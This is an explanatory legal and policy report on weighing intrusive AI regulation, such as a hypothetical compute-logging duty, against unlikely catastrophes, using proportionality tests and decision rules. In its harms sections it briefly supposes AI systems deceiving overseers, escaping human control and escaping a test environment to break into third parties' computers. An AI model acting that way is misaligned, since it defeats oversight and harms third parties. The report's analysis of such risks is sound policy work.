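# How courts and regulators weigh intrusive measures against unlikely but catastrophic AI harms

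## The legal problem and the terms needed to follow it

Public authorities often restrict people's rights to prevent harm, and in most legal systems the people affected can ask a court whether the restriction was lawful. When the harm is familiar, the court can use estimates of how often it occurs, such as police figures on burglaries or health ministry figures on deaths from a disease. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a harder case. A government may want to know who is training very large AI models, inspect the laboratories that build them, or halt a model altogether. It may then have to justify the intrusion by the risk of a catastrophe that no AI system has ever caused and whose probability nobody can state.

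The intrusion is certain and immediate, because companies hand over confidential information and pay for compliance from the first day, whether or not the danger is real. If the catastrophe never comes, nobody can tell whether the measure prevented it or there was nothing to prevent. A court that insists on proof of the danger may leave the government unable to act until the harm has happened. But judicial review no longer limits the government if the size of the imagined harm is enough to decide the case, because a government can always describe something worse.

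### Proportionality in four steps

Most constitutional courts handle conflicts between a right and a public interest with a test called proportionality. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) traces the test's spread from Germany around the world. The judge first checks that the measure serves a legitimate aim, and then that it is rationally related to that aim, which is called suitability. The third step is necessity, where the government loses if a less intrusive measure would achieve the aim equally well. Only a measure that passes these three steps reaches balancing, where the judge weighs the burden on the right against the measure's benefit.

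A dispute over cameras in a Romanian block of flats illustrates the steps. In 2016 the owners' association voted to install three cameras, facing the front of the building, the ground-floor hallway and the inside of the lift. Vandals had repeatedly damaged the lift, and thieves had broken into several flats. One owner, TK, went to court to have the cameras removed. The Romanian court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered them in *TK v Asociația de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA* (2019). The provision at issue, from the EU's former data protection directive, had three conditions of its own, but the CJEU's reasoning was close to the general test.

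Protecting the property, health and life of the residents was a legitimate aim. The CJEU did not treat suitability separately, but it did say that limits on the cameras must leave the system effective. On necessity, the court counted in the association's favour that it had first tried an intercom and magnetic card entry, and that the thefts had continued. The association also had to consider whether cameras running only at night or outside working hours would be enough. The court left the balancing to the Romanian judges, telling them to weigh how sensitive the images were, how many people could see them and what the residents could reasonably expect against the importance of safety in the building.

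One of the Romanian court's questions, whether the danger must be proven and present at the time, bears directly on AI. The CJEU replied that the interest behind the cameras "must not be hypothetical" when the recording takes place, but that the safety of people and property need not have been compromised before. The building had already had burglaries, so the court did not have to say what else could make a danger more than hypothetical. An authority worried about an AI catastrophe has no comparable past incidents to cite. The case also concerned a private association rather than a state, so it applies to public surveillance only by analogy.

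### Which courts use which test

Courts in Germany, Canada, South Africa and Israel apply the test in full. Stone Sweet and Mathews note that the EU courts and the Strasbourg court, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, normally leave out the separate step on legitimate aim. This difference matters little for AI measures, because preventing mass death is a legitimate aim anywhere.

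More depends on how strictly a court handles the last step, which weighs a measure's burden against its benefit. In EU law a measure fails this step only if the burden clearly outweighs the benefit, and regulators have some discretion where the assessment is technically complex. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply these rules to a duty that took effect in August 2025, requiring developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. They find no established method for deciding when such an evaluation is proportionate, and they accept that the final weighing needs a normative judgement. If a laboratory test on a single model needs such a judgement, surveillance of a whole industry very likely does too.

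The United States is a partial exception. Under strict scrutiny, a demanding standard used by its courts, the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored measure. Narrow tailoring resembles the necessity step. But once the government has shown both, it wins, and the judge does not go on to ask whether even the mildest effective measure imposes too great a burden. Other American standards are far more lenient, and searches and emergency powers have their own rules. Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, argues that earlier American debates over "balancing" took place without knowledge of how structured proportionality works elsewhere. She argues that the structure makes decisions more transparent, even when they involve closely contested values.

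Some critics of proportionality fear that judges will defer to governments and weaken rights by balancing them against other interests, while others fear that judges will take over policymaking. Stone Sweet and Mathews answer that the procedure does not dictate any outcome. That is a fair defence, but it is also the difficulty here, because the four steps require a judge to compare burden and benefit without giving a way to measure a benefit that consists of a small or unknown reduction in the chance of a disaster.

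### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The benefits a judge can count in favor of a measure depend on what is known about the harm it is meant to prevent. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws on a century of hazards that regulators were slow to control, distinguishes three states of knowledge. Under risk, people know all the possible outcomes and can give each a sound probability. The agency places asbestos in this category from 1965 onward, because the diseases and their probabilities are known. Under uncertainty, people can name the outcomes but have no adequate basis for the probabilities, often because the activity is new. Under ignorance, some of the outcomes are themselves unknown. The standard example is chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that seemed safer than the substances they replaced. Until scientists proposed a mechanism in 1974, nobody appreciated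 that an ozone hole was possible, so no risk assessment could have included it. Deep uncertainty covers both uncertainty and ignorance, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the full list of outcomes.

Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, adds ambiguity, which is disagreement about what counts as harm. Ambiguity matters less here because nobody disputes that an engineered epidemic would be harmful. More usefully here, he argues that experts facing uncertainty can always write down a probability, but their calculations cannot yield a single objective value.

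Suppose one expert estimates a one-in-a-hundred chance that a monitoring measure will avert a disaster that would kill a million people, and another estimates a one-in-a-million chance. The measure's expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) is 10,000 lives on the first estimate and one life on the second. The burden is the same either way, so the result of the balancing depends on which expert the judge believes. A rule such as maximin (choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad) requires no probabilities, but it can favour very burdensome measures against very unlikely dangers.

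The philosopher Dominic Roser argues that the distinction between risk and uncertainty does not matter in practice, because policymakers nearly always have subjective probabilities. He thinks a decision rule should use even poor ones if they are the best available. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises his argument and adds that he would still follow precautionary intuitions. His case for using poor estimates is persuasive for an official who has to decide soon. But a judge reviews another person's decision and owes the losing side reasons, and an estimate based on one adviser's hunch gives her very little to check.

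### The harms and the measures

Three kinds of AI catastrophe are at issue. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it might enable powerful cyberattacks, or it might escape human control by deceiving or hiding from the people who oversee it. President Biden's Executive Order 14,110 of October 2023 named these risks, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, uses its wording. President Trump has since revoked the order, but the list is still convenient. It excludes harms such as discrimination by a hiring program or a faulty credit score. Those harms can be serious, but they happen often enough to produce statistics, and courts have ways of dealing with them.

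Weapons and cyberattacks are mostly matters of uncertainty, because an epidemic or a long power failure is easy enough to describe, but nobody knows how often AI would cause one. Loss of control is arguably closer to ignorance, since nobody can list the ways it might happen.

Against these harms a government can choose among measures that run, roughly, from light to heavy:

- Reporting: a developer tells an authority that it is training a large model, and perhaps what its own safety tests found.
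- Logging: a third party, such as the company that rents out the computers, records what its customers do and passes the record on.
- Inspection: officials enter a laboratory or data centre, examine documents and systems, and may test the model themselves.
- Suspension: an authority orders a developer to stop training, selling or running a model.

The order is not strict. A two-day inspection of one company under suspicion may well intrude less than a permanent log of everybody. But the order matters at the necessity step, because a judge reviewing a suspension will want to know why an inspection would not have been enough. Mougan and colleagues recommend a similar progression for model evaluations, starting with cheap question-and-answer tests and moving to long, realistic ones only when the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. This works well if a model that fails the easy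 test can safely be ruled out as a risk, and if there is time to run the longer tests.

### The example logging duty

This report uses one hypothetical measure, the example logging duty, to compare the legal tests. Cloud providers must record every customer's AI training runs above a set size and report them to a public authority, even if no one is suspected of wrongdoing. The record contains the customer's name, the date and the amount of compute, but not the training data or the model. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, which engineers measure in operations or in chips and hours.

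The logging duty burdens both cloud providers and their customers, and a court may treat the two groups differently. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) did so when it reviewed a law that made telecommunications companies store data about everyone's calls and messages. In *Data retention unconstitutional in its present form*, the court found the technical effort and cost to the companies proportionate, although it held data retention unconstitutional in its form at the time. The logging duty, too, would probably face serious legal difficulty over its effect on customers rather than on cloud providers. The factors from the Romanian case apply to the customers. Their records come from no public source, which makes the interference graver, and much depends on how many officials can read them.

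Compute is attractive to log because an authority can measure it, estimate it before training starts and verify it afterwards. But it is an indirect sign of danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that a model's errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute grows, while its practical abilities can jump. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored. A log entry can therefore help an authority decide which models to examine, but it does not show whether they are dangerous. The article treats a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny.

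The compute threshold is also hard to keep at the right level. The article cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, a training run one-sixteenth the size would reach the same performance after three years. The authority would then have to lower the threshold and log many more customers, or accept that it misses models as capable as those it once caught. There is also no agreed way to measure the size of a run. Most estimates count only the final round of basic training, while the EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to refine the model afterward and to generate artificial training data.

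### Three levels of evidence

Legal systems choose how much an authority must show before it acts, and they have chosen differently for different purposes. For example, Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, which the European Environment Agency includes in a table of standards of proof, let regulators act on a scientific suspicion of risk but required manufacturers to establish safety beyond all reasonable doubt. The standard of proof is separate from the kind of evidence available, which for AI catastrophes falls into three levels.

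Warning evidence is expert judgement, surveys, theory and scenarios indicating that a catastrophe is possible. Test evidence is results from controlled evaluations showing that a model can perform a dangerous task. Incident evidence is a record of harm or unauthorised action by an AI system outside a test. If a model escapes its test environment and breaks into a third party's computers, the record of that is incident evidence, even though the episode began as a test.

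A lack of known incidents can mean that there is no danger or that nobody has looked. British officials identified mad cow disease in 1986 but did not begin research into whether cows pass it to their calves until 1989. The research eventually showed that they do. In the meantime, according to the European Environment Agency, the government kept reassuring the public by citing a lack of evidence, even though nobody was looking for any. Supporters of the logging duty can similarly argue that the authority lacks evidence partly because it has no log. Opponents can reasonably reply that all surveillance yields information, so this argument would justify any surveillance.

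The sections below therefore apply each legal test to the logging duty three times, first with warning evidence alone, then with test evidence added, and finally with incident evidence as well. The duty stays the same throughout, so any change in the answer comes from the evidence.

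## Expected value, maximin and regret when probabilities are unknown

A government defending the example logging duty has to explain why changing the odds of a disaster justifies a definite burden today, when nobody knows those odds. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has several rules for such cases. Each uses a list of available actions, a list of possible states of the world, and a value w(a, s) for taking action a when state s is the true one. Theorists broadly agree that one should discard any action if an alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains that there is no single best way to choose among the remaining actions, only reasonable ways. A court therefore cannot settle a case by citing decision theory, but it can use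 the theory to identify the assumptions in a government's argument.

### One choice under four rules

An example with invented numbers shows how far the rules diverge. Monitoring AI training costs 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 10,000. Without monitoring, the probability of catastrophe is p, which experts put anywhere between one in a million and one in a hundred. Monitoring cuts this probability by a fifth, assuming that officials who learn of a dangerous project will sometimes stop it in time.

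Under expected value, the authority compares average losses. The average loss is 10,000p without monitoring and 1 + 8,000p with it, so monitoring has the lower average loss only when p is above 1 in 2,000. Since that figure lies inside the experts' range, the authority can't use this rule to decide until someone picks a probability.

American lawyers know this comparison from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, was less than the probability of the accident, P, times the loss, L:

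B < P × L

For a precaution that only reduces a risk, P must be the reduction in probability. In the illustration, monitoring lowers the probability by p/5, so an official who multiplies the full probability by the loss overstates the benefit of monitoring fivefold. The German sliding scale of harm and probability follows a similar logic, as does the legal theorist Robert Alexy's weight formula for balancing rights.

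The other rules in the table don't require a single agreed probability. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) gives the formulas for expected value, maximin and minimax regret. Maximin over probabilities comes from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

| Rule | Formula | Monitoring | No monitoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Highest sum of P(s) × w(a, s) | −1 − 8,000p | −10,000p | Monitor if p exceeds 1 in 2,000 |
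| Maximin over outcomes | Highest minimum of w(a, s) | −10,001 | −10,000 | Do not monitor |
| Maximin over probabilities | Highest minimum expected value for any p in the range | −81 | −100 | Monitor |
| Minimax regret | Lowest maximum of [best w(b, s) − w(a, s)] | about 1 | 19 | Monitor |

Under plain maximin, monitoring is the worse choice because the catastrophe can still happen, and the authority would then bear the burdens of monitoring as well. The same reasoning rules out every precaution that imposes a burden and leaves the disaster possible. Politicians who defend surveillance by pointing to the worst case are therefore relying on some other rule.

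Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applies maximin to expected values instead of individual outcomes. The authority works out each action's expected value for every probability in the range, then compares the lowest figures. These occur at a probability of one in a hundred, where the average loss is 81 with monitoring and 100 with doing nothing. In this example the authority acts as if the most pessimistic expert were right, so its decision depends a good deal on who counts as an expert.

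The statistician Leonard Savage developed the idea of regret, which is the gap between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved in the same state. Here each possible value of p is a state. If p is one in a million, monitoring causes a loss of 1 and prevents an expected loss of 0.002, so its regret is 0.998. If p is one in a hundred, not monitoring avoids the loss of 1 but allows an expected loss of 20, so its regret is 19. Minimax regret picks the action with the smaller maximum regret. Manski warns that people confuse this rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases.

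The result also depends on what counts as a state. If the states are outcomes instead of probabilities, the worst regret from not monitoring is 9,999, in the case where monitoring would have averted the catastrophe. Monitoring would then have the smaller worst regret, however improbable that case was. A government that argues from regret should therefore say what it has counted as a state.

When the states are possible probabilities, the regret criterion reduces to a simple rule. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) derives it for a doctor who can either watch a patient or treat aggressively, and who knows only a range for the probability of illness. The doctor should treat if the midpoint of the range is above the break-even probability. The same algebra applies to monitoring, where the midpoint is about 1 in 200, ten times the break-even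 probability, so the rule favors monitoring.

Replacing the optimists' one in a million with one in a billion would barely change that midpoint, so the result depends almost entirely on the pessimists' figure. Minimax regret favors monitoring if the top of the range exceeds about 1 in 1,000, and maximin over probabilities favors it if the top exceeds 1 in 2,000. If the most pessimistic credible expert said 1 in 1,500, maximin would favor monitoring and minimax regret would not.

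Manski also considers a planner who can treat some people one way and the rest another. Under minimax regret, the planner would then use a mixture, which limits the damage from either mistake. If costs and benefits grew in proportion to coverage, the authority in the illustration would monitor 95 percent of AI training. This approach suits patients because they do not choose their treatment group, but AI developers can choose their cloud provider, and the dangerous ones might well move to the unmonitored 5 percent.

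### How much the range has to narrow

Courts may not need a precise probability if the evidence shows which side of the break-even point it falls on. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but the rule is worth having because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. He calls this bounded uncertainty and the method break-even analysis. He accepts that the method fails when the possible harms range from nothing to extinction and the possible gains range from nothing to enormous.

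The illustration lies between these cases. Break-even analysis does not decide it but identifies the evidence that would. If tests of a model convinced the optimists that p was at least 1 in 1,000, monitoring would be the better choice under every rule in the table except plain maximin. If research instead persuaded the pessimists that p was below 1 in 2,000, monitoring would be the worse choice under every rule. Warning evidence will usually leave the range about as wide as it was, because the range is wide due to disagreement among experts.

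In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner proposed inferring a disaster's implied probability from what a government spends to prevent it. The implied probability is the spending divided by the loss the government hopes to avoid. An authority that spends 1 unit to remove a fifth of the risk of a 10,000-unit loss is implicitly claiming that p, the probability of that loss, is at least 1 in 2,000. A judge can ask what supports that claim, which is easier than asking for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

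Another shortcut is the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all the probabilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary, and the illustration supports him, because the result can depend on a choice of method that the evidence doesn't settle. The average value of p is about 1 in 200 if every value in the range counts equally and about 1 in 920 if every order of magnitude does, and monitoring is the better choice either way. But if the optimists revise their figure from one in a million to one in a trillion, the second average falls to about 1 in 2,300 and monitoring is no longer the better choice, while the first stays at about 1 in 200.

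All these rules also assume a complete list of states, which nobody has for loss of control over AI. Dominitz and Manski add an unlisted state. The authority gives it a weight between 0 and 1 and sets limits on how much better one action could be than another in that state. Suppose the listed states favour leaving AI unmonitored by 1 unit. If the unlisted state has a weight of 0.1 and monitoring would be at least 20 units better there, monitoring is the better choice, because 0.1 × 20 is more than 1. The precautionary principle says that authorities may act against a serious risk before science has proved it real, and this method gives that principle a definite form. But Dominitz and Manski admit that a decision maker may struggle to state the weight, and a judge reviewing it would have even less basis for assessing it.

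### Arguments about maximin

John Rawls, whose theory of justice made maximin famous, thought it suitable only under special conditions. As Sunstein describes them, the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and would otherwise risk an outcome that one can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should take B, because the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

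The logging duty does fairly well on the condition about gains, because society gives up little when a cloud provider reports a customer's name and the size of a training run. An order to suspend a model that hospitals and businesses use every day would do much worse. But unlike option B, which removes any chance of being shot, a log leaves the catastrophe possible. Supporters of the duty therefore need either maximin over probabilities or a package of measures strong enough to rule out the catastrophe, and such a package would be far more intrusive.

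Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic reintroduces probability, since calling a threat realistic means judging that it is not too improbable. His approach still helps courts because they can decide whether a threat is credible without putting a number on its probability, and they routinely answer yes-or-no questions of that kind.

The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin makes people's choices depend on extremely unlikely events. Someone with a dull job would have to refuse a much better one in another city if taking it meant flying, because the plane might crash. Harsanyi thought people should instead assign subjective probabilities and maximise expected utility. His example refutes maximin as a general rule but does little to weaken Gardiner's version, because two of Gardiner's conditions fail: the traveller has good statistics on air crashes and cares a great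 deal about the job. Harsanyi's stronger point is that people always have some probabilities in mind. Dominic Roser holds the same view of policymakers, though this leaves open whether a court can rely on such probabilities.

Sunstein has become less favorable to maximin. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he described it as an appealing rule whenever uncertainty is present. A year later, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defended precautions against worst cases on three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later, and uncertainty differs from risk. The first two are reasons to apply expected value properly, and only the third is a reason to depart from it.

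By 2020 Sunstein was much more critical of maximin. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, though he allows four exceptions. One covers worst cases that are very bad and not improbable, where ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour acting. In his 2024 article he adds that eliminating a worst case can impose high costs, destroy large benefits or create new risks of unknown size. For example, a ban could block a model that might have helped to cure a disease.

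Sunstein makes a separate argument for acting early against irreversible harms. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) says that regulators who do not know the size or likelihood of such a harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) contrasts "act, then learn" with "wait and learn" and finds waiting risky when the damage may become impossible to undo. This is probably the best argument from decision theory for the logging duty. A log prevents nothing by itself, but it preserves the authority's ability to inspect or suspend in time if test evidence turns bad. Sunstein also notes a limit to the argument, which is that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs one way. For example, customers whose confidential records leak cannot make them secret again.

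### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

The illustration fixes the loss at 10,000, but the size of an AI catastrophe is itself uncertain. Very large disasters add little to the average loss if losses are thin-tailed, because they are so much rarer than large ones, but they can dominate the average if losses are fat-tailed. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x is k/x, for some small constant k. Losses between 10 and 100 then add k × ln 10 to the expected loss, as do losses between 100 and 1,000 and every tenfold range after that. The total grows without limit unless the analyst sets a maximum loss.

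The economist Martin Weitzman made an argument of this kind about climate change. He argued that because there are few data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, extreme warming remains probable enough to dominate the cost-benefit calculation, and the result depends on how the analyst values the worst outcomes. Sunstein cited his work and accepted that including some risk of catastrophe dramatically changes the assessment of climate policy. The argument is weaker for AI because nobody has data on AI losses comparable to the physical models and temperature records that climate scientists use to estimate the probability of extreme warming. A fat tail in an AI estimate is therefore largely the analyst's assumption.

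Even with thin tails, expected value always lets a government justify the same measure with weaker evidence by imagining a bigger disaster, which worries many lawyers. If the loss in the illustration were 10 million instead of 10,000, the break-even probability would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2 million. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that strong precaution gives no guidance, because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, quotes Sunstein as saying that a universal "One Percent Doctrine", which would forbid any action with a 1 percent chance of significant harm, would likely result in paralysis. The blogger agrees but complains that Sunstein's narrower precautionary principles seem somewhat ad hoc.

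There are good partial answers to this objection. The authority has to show that its measure changes the probability of the disaster, and the size of an imagined loss is no evidence of that. It also has to count remote disasters that the measure might cause. Sunstein notes that technologies may bring "miracles" as well as worst cases, and a tiny chance of an enormous benefit counts against restriction just as a tiny chance of an enormous harm counts in favour. But these answers can still leave a judge with two very large and very uncertain numbers. A credibility requirement like Gardiner's stops the calculation earlier, but it gives no weight to a danger that falls just short of the requirement. The CJEU's demand in the Romanian camera case that the interest "must not be hypothetical" works similarly.

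### The costs of precaution

The cost of 1 in the illustration covers paperwork, but monitoring may also lead to heavier regulation. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the log grows into a general licensing system, with a loss to society of 2,000 in innovation and freedom. That adds 20 to the average loss with monitoring. Even at the pessimists' probability of one in a hundred, that average is now 101, against 100 without monitoring. Monitoring is then the worse choice at every probability in the range and under all four rules. The figure for licensing is as speculative as any figure for the catastrophe, but a court that accepts speculation about one has no principled reason to refuse it about the other.

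The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent critics of heavy precaution in AI policy. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from their project AI as Normal Technology, concludes that they mostly do not. The essay names three marks of an extraordinary measure: it restricts people because of anticipated harms, it burdens actors who are not directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses normal government through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

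The logging duty is precautionary, and it burdens cloud providers and customers whom nobody suspects of anything, but it need not bypass the ordinary legislative process.

AI as Normal Technology also argues that restricting dangerous AI would be harder than restricting nuclear weapons. Enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months. Governments that tried to stop the spread would have to keep extending their controls, perhaps to published models and the movement of researchers. The essay instead proposes resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse. This argument is stronger against bans than against logging, because even a few months' notice of a dangerous capability has some value to people preparing defences. The essay accepts that advance testing could give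 defenders more time. Its main relevance to the necessity step is its claim that a less restrictive alternative exists.

Researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, take a middle position. They are unsure whether the benefits of "pacing", a deliberate slowdown of the most advanced AI development, outweigh its downsides. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore set five criteria for acting now:

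- The measure targets only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.
- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that others are likely to misuse.

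The criterion on costs expresses the idea of minimax regret, since it limits what society loses if the danger turns out to be small. The logging duty probably meets it, and a duty on every provider would not single out the cautious ones. The criterion on targeting is harder to meet, because a compute threshold covers harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. The criterion on misuse is harder still, because a central register of who is training large models would be valuable to competitors, foreign spies and officials with a grudge. Fist and colleagues favour legislation on risk management and incident reports, but they oppose a legal duty to disclose information about the general science of AI progress, even though this would leave some useful information uncollected.

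### Scenario estimates, speed limits and risk ceilings

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to improve the estimates that go into these rules. Analysts cannot give probabilities to events they have not imagined, and they tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. Under the proposal, one team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. Repeating the exercise brings previously unimagined events into the analysis. In the paper's mathematical model, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each catastrophe, so analysts need to estimate both how often catastrophes occur and how their losses are distributed.

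Carpenter and colleagues use American terrorism insurance as their precedent. In 2024 the government sent insurers a questionnaire describing a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asked them to estimate their losses. The passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote covers only losses, and for AI the likelihood is harder to estimate. Underwriters with no claims history would still be using judgement. But a judge could read the scenario, see which steps the estimate depends on and compare the work of several teams, which gives her more to review than one adviser's hunch. The simplest version of the model also assumes thin-tailed losses, and a government relying on it would have to defend that assumption.

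Other researchers look for rules that work well even when probabilities are unknown. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that scales up a technology that may be good or bad and cannot be scaled back down. People learn about the technology by using it and by waiting. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given its own information, and makes that path a cap. The firm pays no charge for going slower but may not exceed the cap, which moves as evidence arrives.

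Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee over all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have within the model. The worst case is a firm that knows no more than the regulator. A firm that goes slower than the cap keeps open the chance to stop if bad news comes, which also benefits society. They also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, it is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep. The model applies maximin to the firm's hidden knowledge and motives, but not to the probability that the technology is bad. It assumes that the regulator and firm start with a shared estimate of that probability, which a court dealing with AI does not have.

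Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who wants to promise two things at once. One is a ceiling on the monthly hazard, meaning the chance per month of losing control of AI. The other is a deadline, so that a rival does not overtake the leading developer. Safety research lowers the hazard, but nobody knows how fast. If h is the final model's hazard without any safety research, c is the ceiling and r is the fastest monthly rate at which research can build protection, development must take at least

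T = ln(h/c) / r

months. In Gan's scenario, h is about 57 times c and r is 0.236, so T is 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

One policy does keep them, provided research is at least 0.69 times as productive. It puts all computing power into safety for a year and then resumes development. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two years.

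These figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they are not estimates. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe between 5 and 10 percent. Lowering the 75 percent leaves his productivity thresholds unchanged, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. A government would then have to prove how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured either. A ceiling would also require outside assessors to estimate the hazard itself, which is the missing number. Rules that fix how a developer divides its computing power are easier to check, but the example log would not be enough to check them, because it records how much computing power a customer used and not how much went to safety.

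*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies minimax regret to such rules. It measures each rule's regret in percentage points of catastrophe probability, compared with the best rule a regulator could have picked if it had known how well safety research works. This brings the illustration's method closer to an actual policy choice, but the analysis still takes the hazards as given.

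At the necessity step, a court would also consider whether developers might slow down without a legal duty. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, and leaders of rival companies supported him. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When the hazard is high, it is stable for both firms to pace but not for both to race. At intermediate levels either outcome can be stable, so the firms may race even though pacing was possible. A government could use this result to argue that voluntary restraint is unreliable unless the firms believe the danger is high. It would need evidence of what they believe, which it could seek in their internal risk assessments.

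## How constitutional balancing discounts uncertain facts

Judges who balance a right against a public interest seldom have probabilities to work with. They describe intrusions as "serious" and fears as "plausible", and the German legal theorist Robert Alexy worked out how such rough grades might combine. His *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) starts from what he calls the law of balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

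He takes his grades from decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court treated a duty to print health warnings on tobacco as a minor interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their trade, whereas a total ban would have been a serious one. Because smoking is very dangerous, the court found the duty obviously justified. Judges also use such grades when nothing can be measured in numbers. A satirical magazine, *Titanic*, called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court awarded him 12,000 marks in damages. The constitutional court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression. It found that the first insult, part of a running joke about surnames, was a moderate breach of the officer's rights at most and could not justify damages. It let the damages for the second insult stand because that breach was serious.

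### The weight formula

Alexy's full formula compares the right that a measure restricts (side 1) with the interest that the measure protects (side 2):

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

I is the intensity of the interference, scored 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. On side 2, I is the damage the protected interest would suffer if the state did nothing. A is the abstract importance of the right or interest, which can take the same three values. The right to life, for example, ranks above the general freedom to do as one likes. R is the reliability of the factual premises, scored 1 if they are reliable, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if merely not evidently false. The right prevails if W is above 1, the measure stands if W is below 1, and the two sides tie if W is exactly 1.

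The formula accounts for reliability through Alexy's second law of balancing, which requires more certain factual premises the more heavily a measure interferes with a constitutional right.

In the logging duty example, suppose first that the customers' rights and the protection of life have equal abstract importance, so A cancels out. Customers will certainly lose control of some records, so R₁ is 1. An AI catastrophe would be serious, so I₂ is 4. But if the authority has only warning evidence, its premises may be no better than "not evidently false", which makes R₂ 1/4. The authority's side then weighs 4 × 1/4 = 1. A serious intrusion on the customers' rights outweighs it at 4 × 1 = 4, while a light intrusion ties with it at 1 × 1 = 1.

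Suppose also that test evidence makes the premises plausible and incident evidence makes them reliable. The results are then:

| Intrusion | Warning evidence only (4 × 1/4 = 1) | Test evidence added (4 × 1/2 = 2) | Incident evidence added (4 × 1 = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | Tie | Duty stands | Duty stands |
| Moderate (2) | Duty fails | Tie | Duty stands |
| Serious (4) | Duty fails | Duty fails | Tie |

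A tie leaves the choice to the legislature. Martin Borowski's *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* gives the example of a parliament that limits nitrogen oxide from coal plants to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If the burden on business and the remaining harm to the environment are both moderate, the constitution requires neither a higher limit nor a lower one, and the court must uphold the limit. Likewise, a parliament facing a tie over the logging duty may adopt or reject it.

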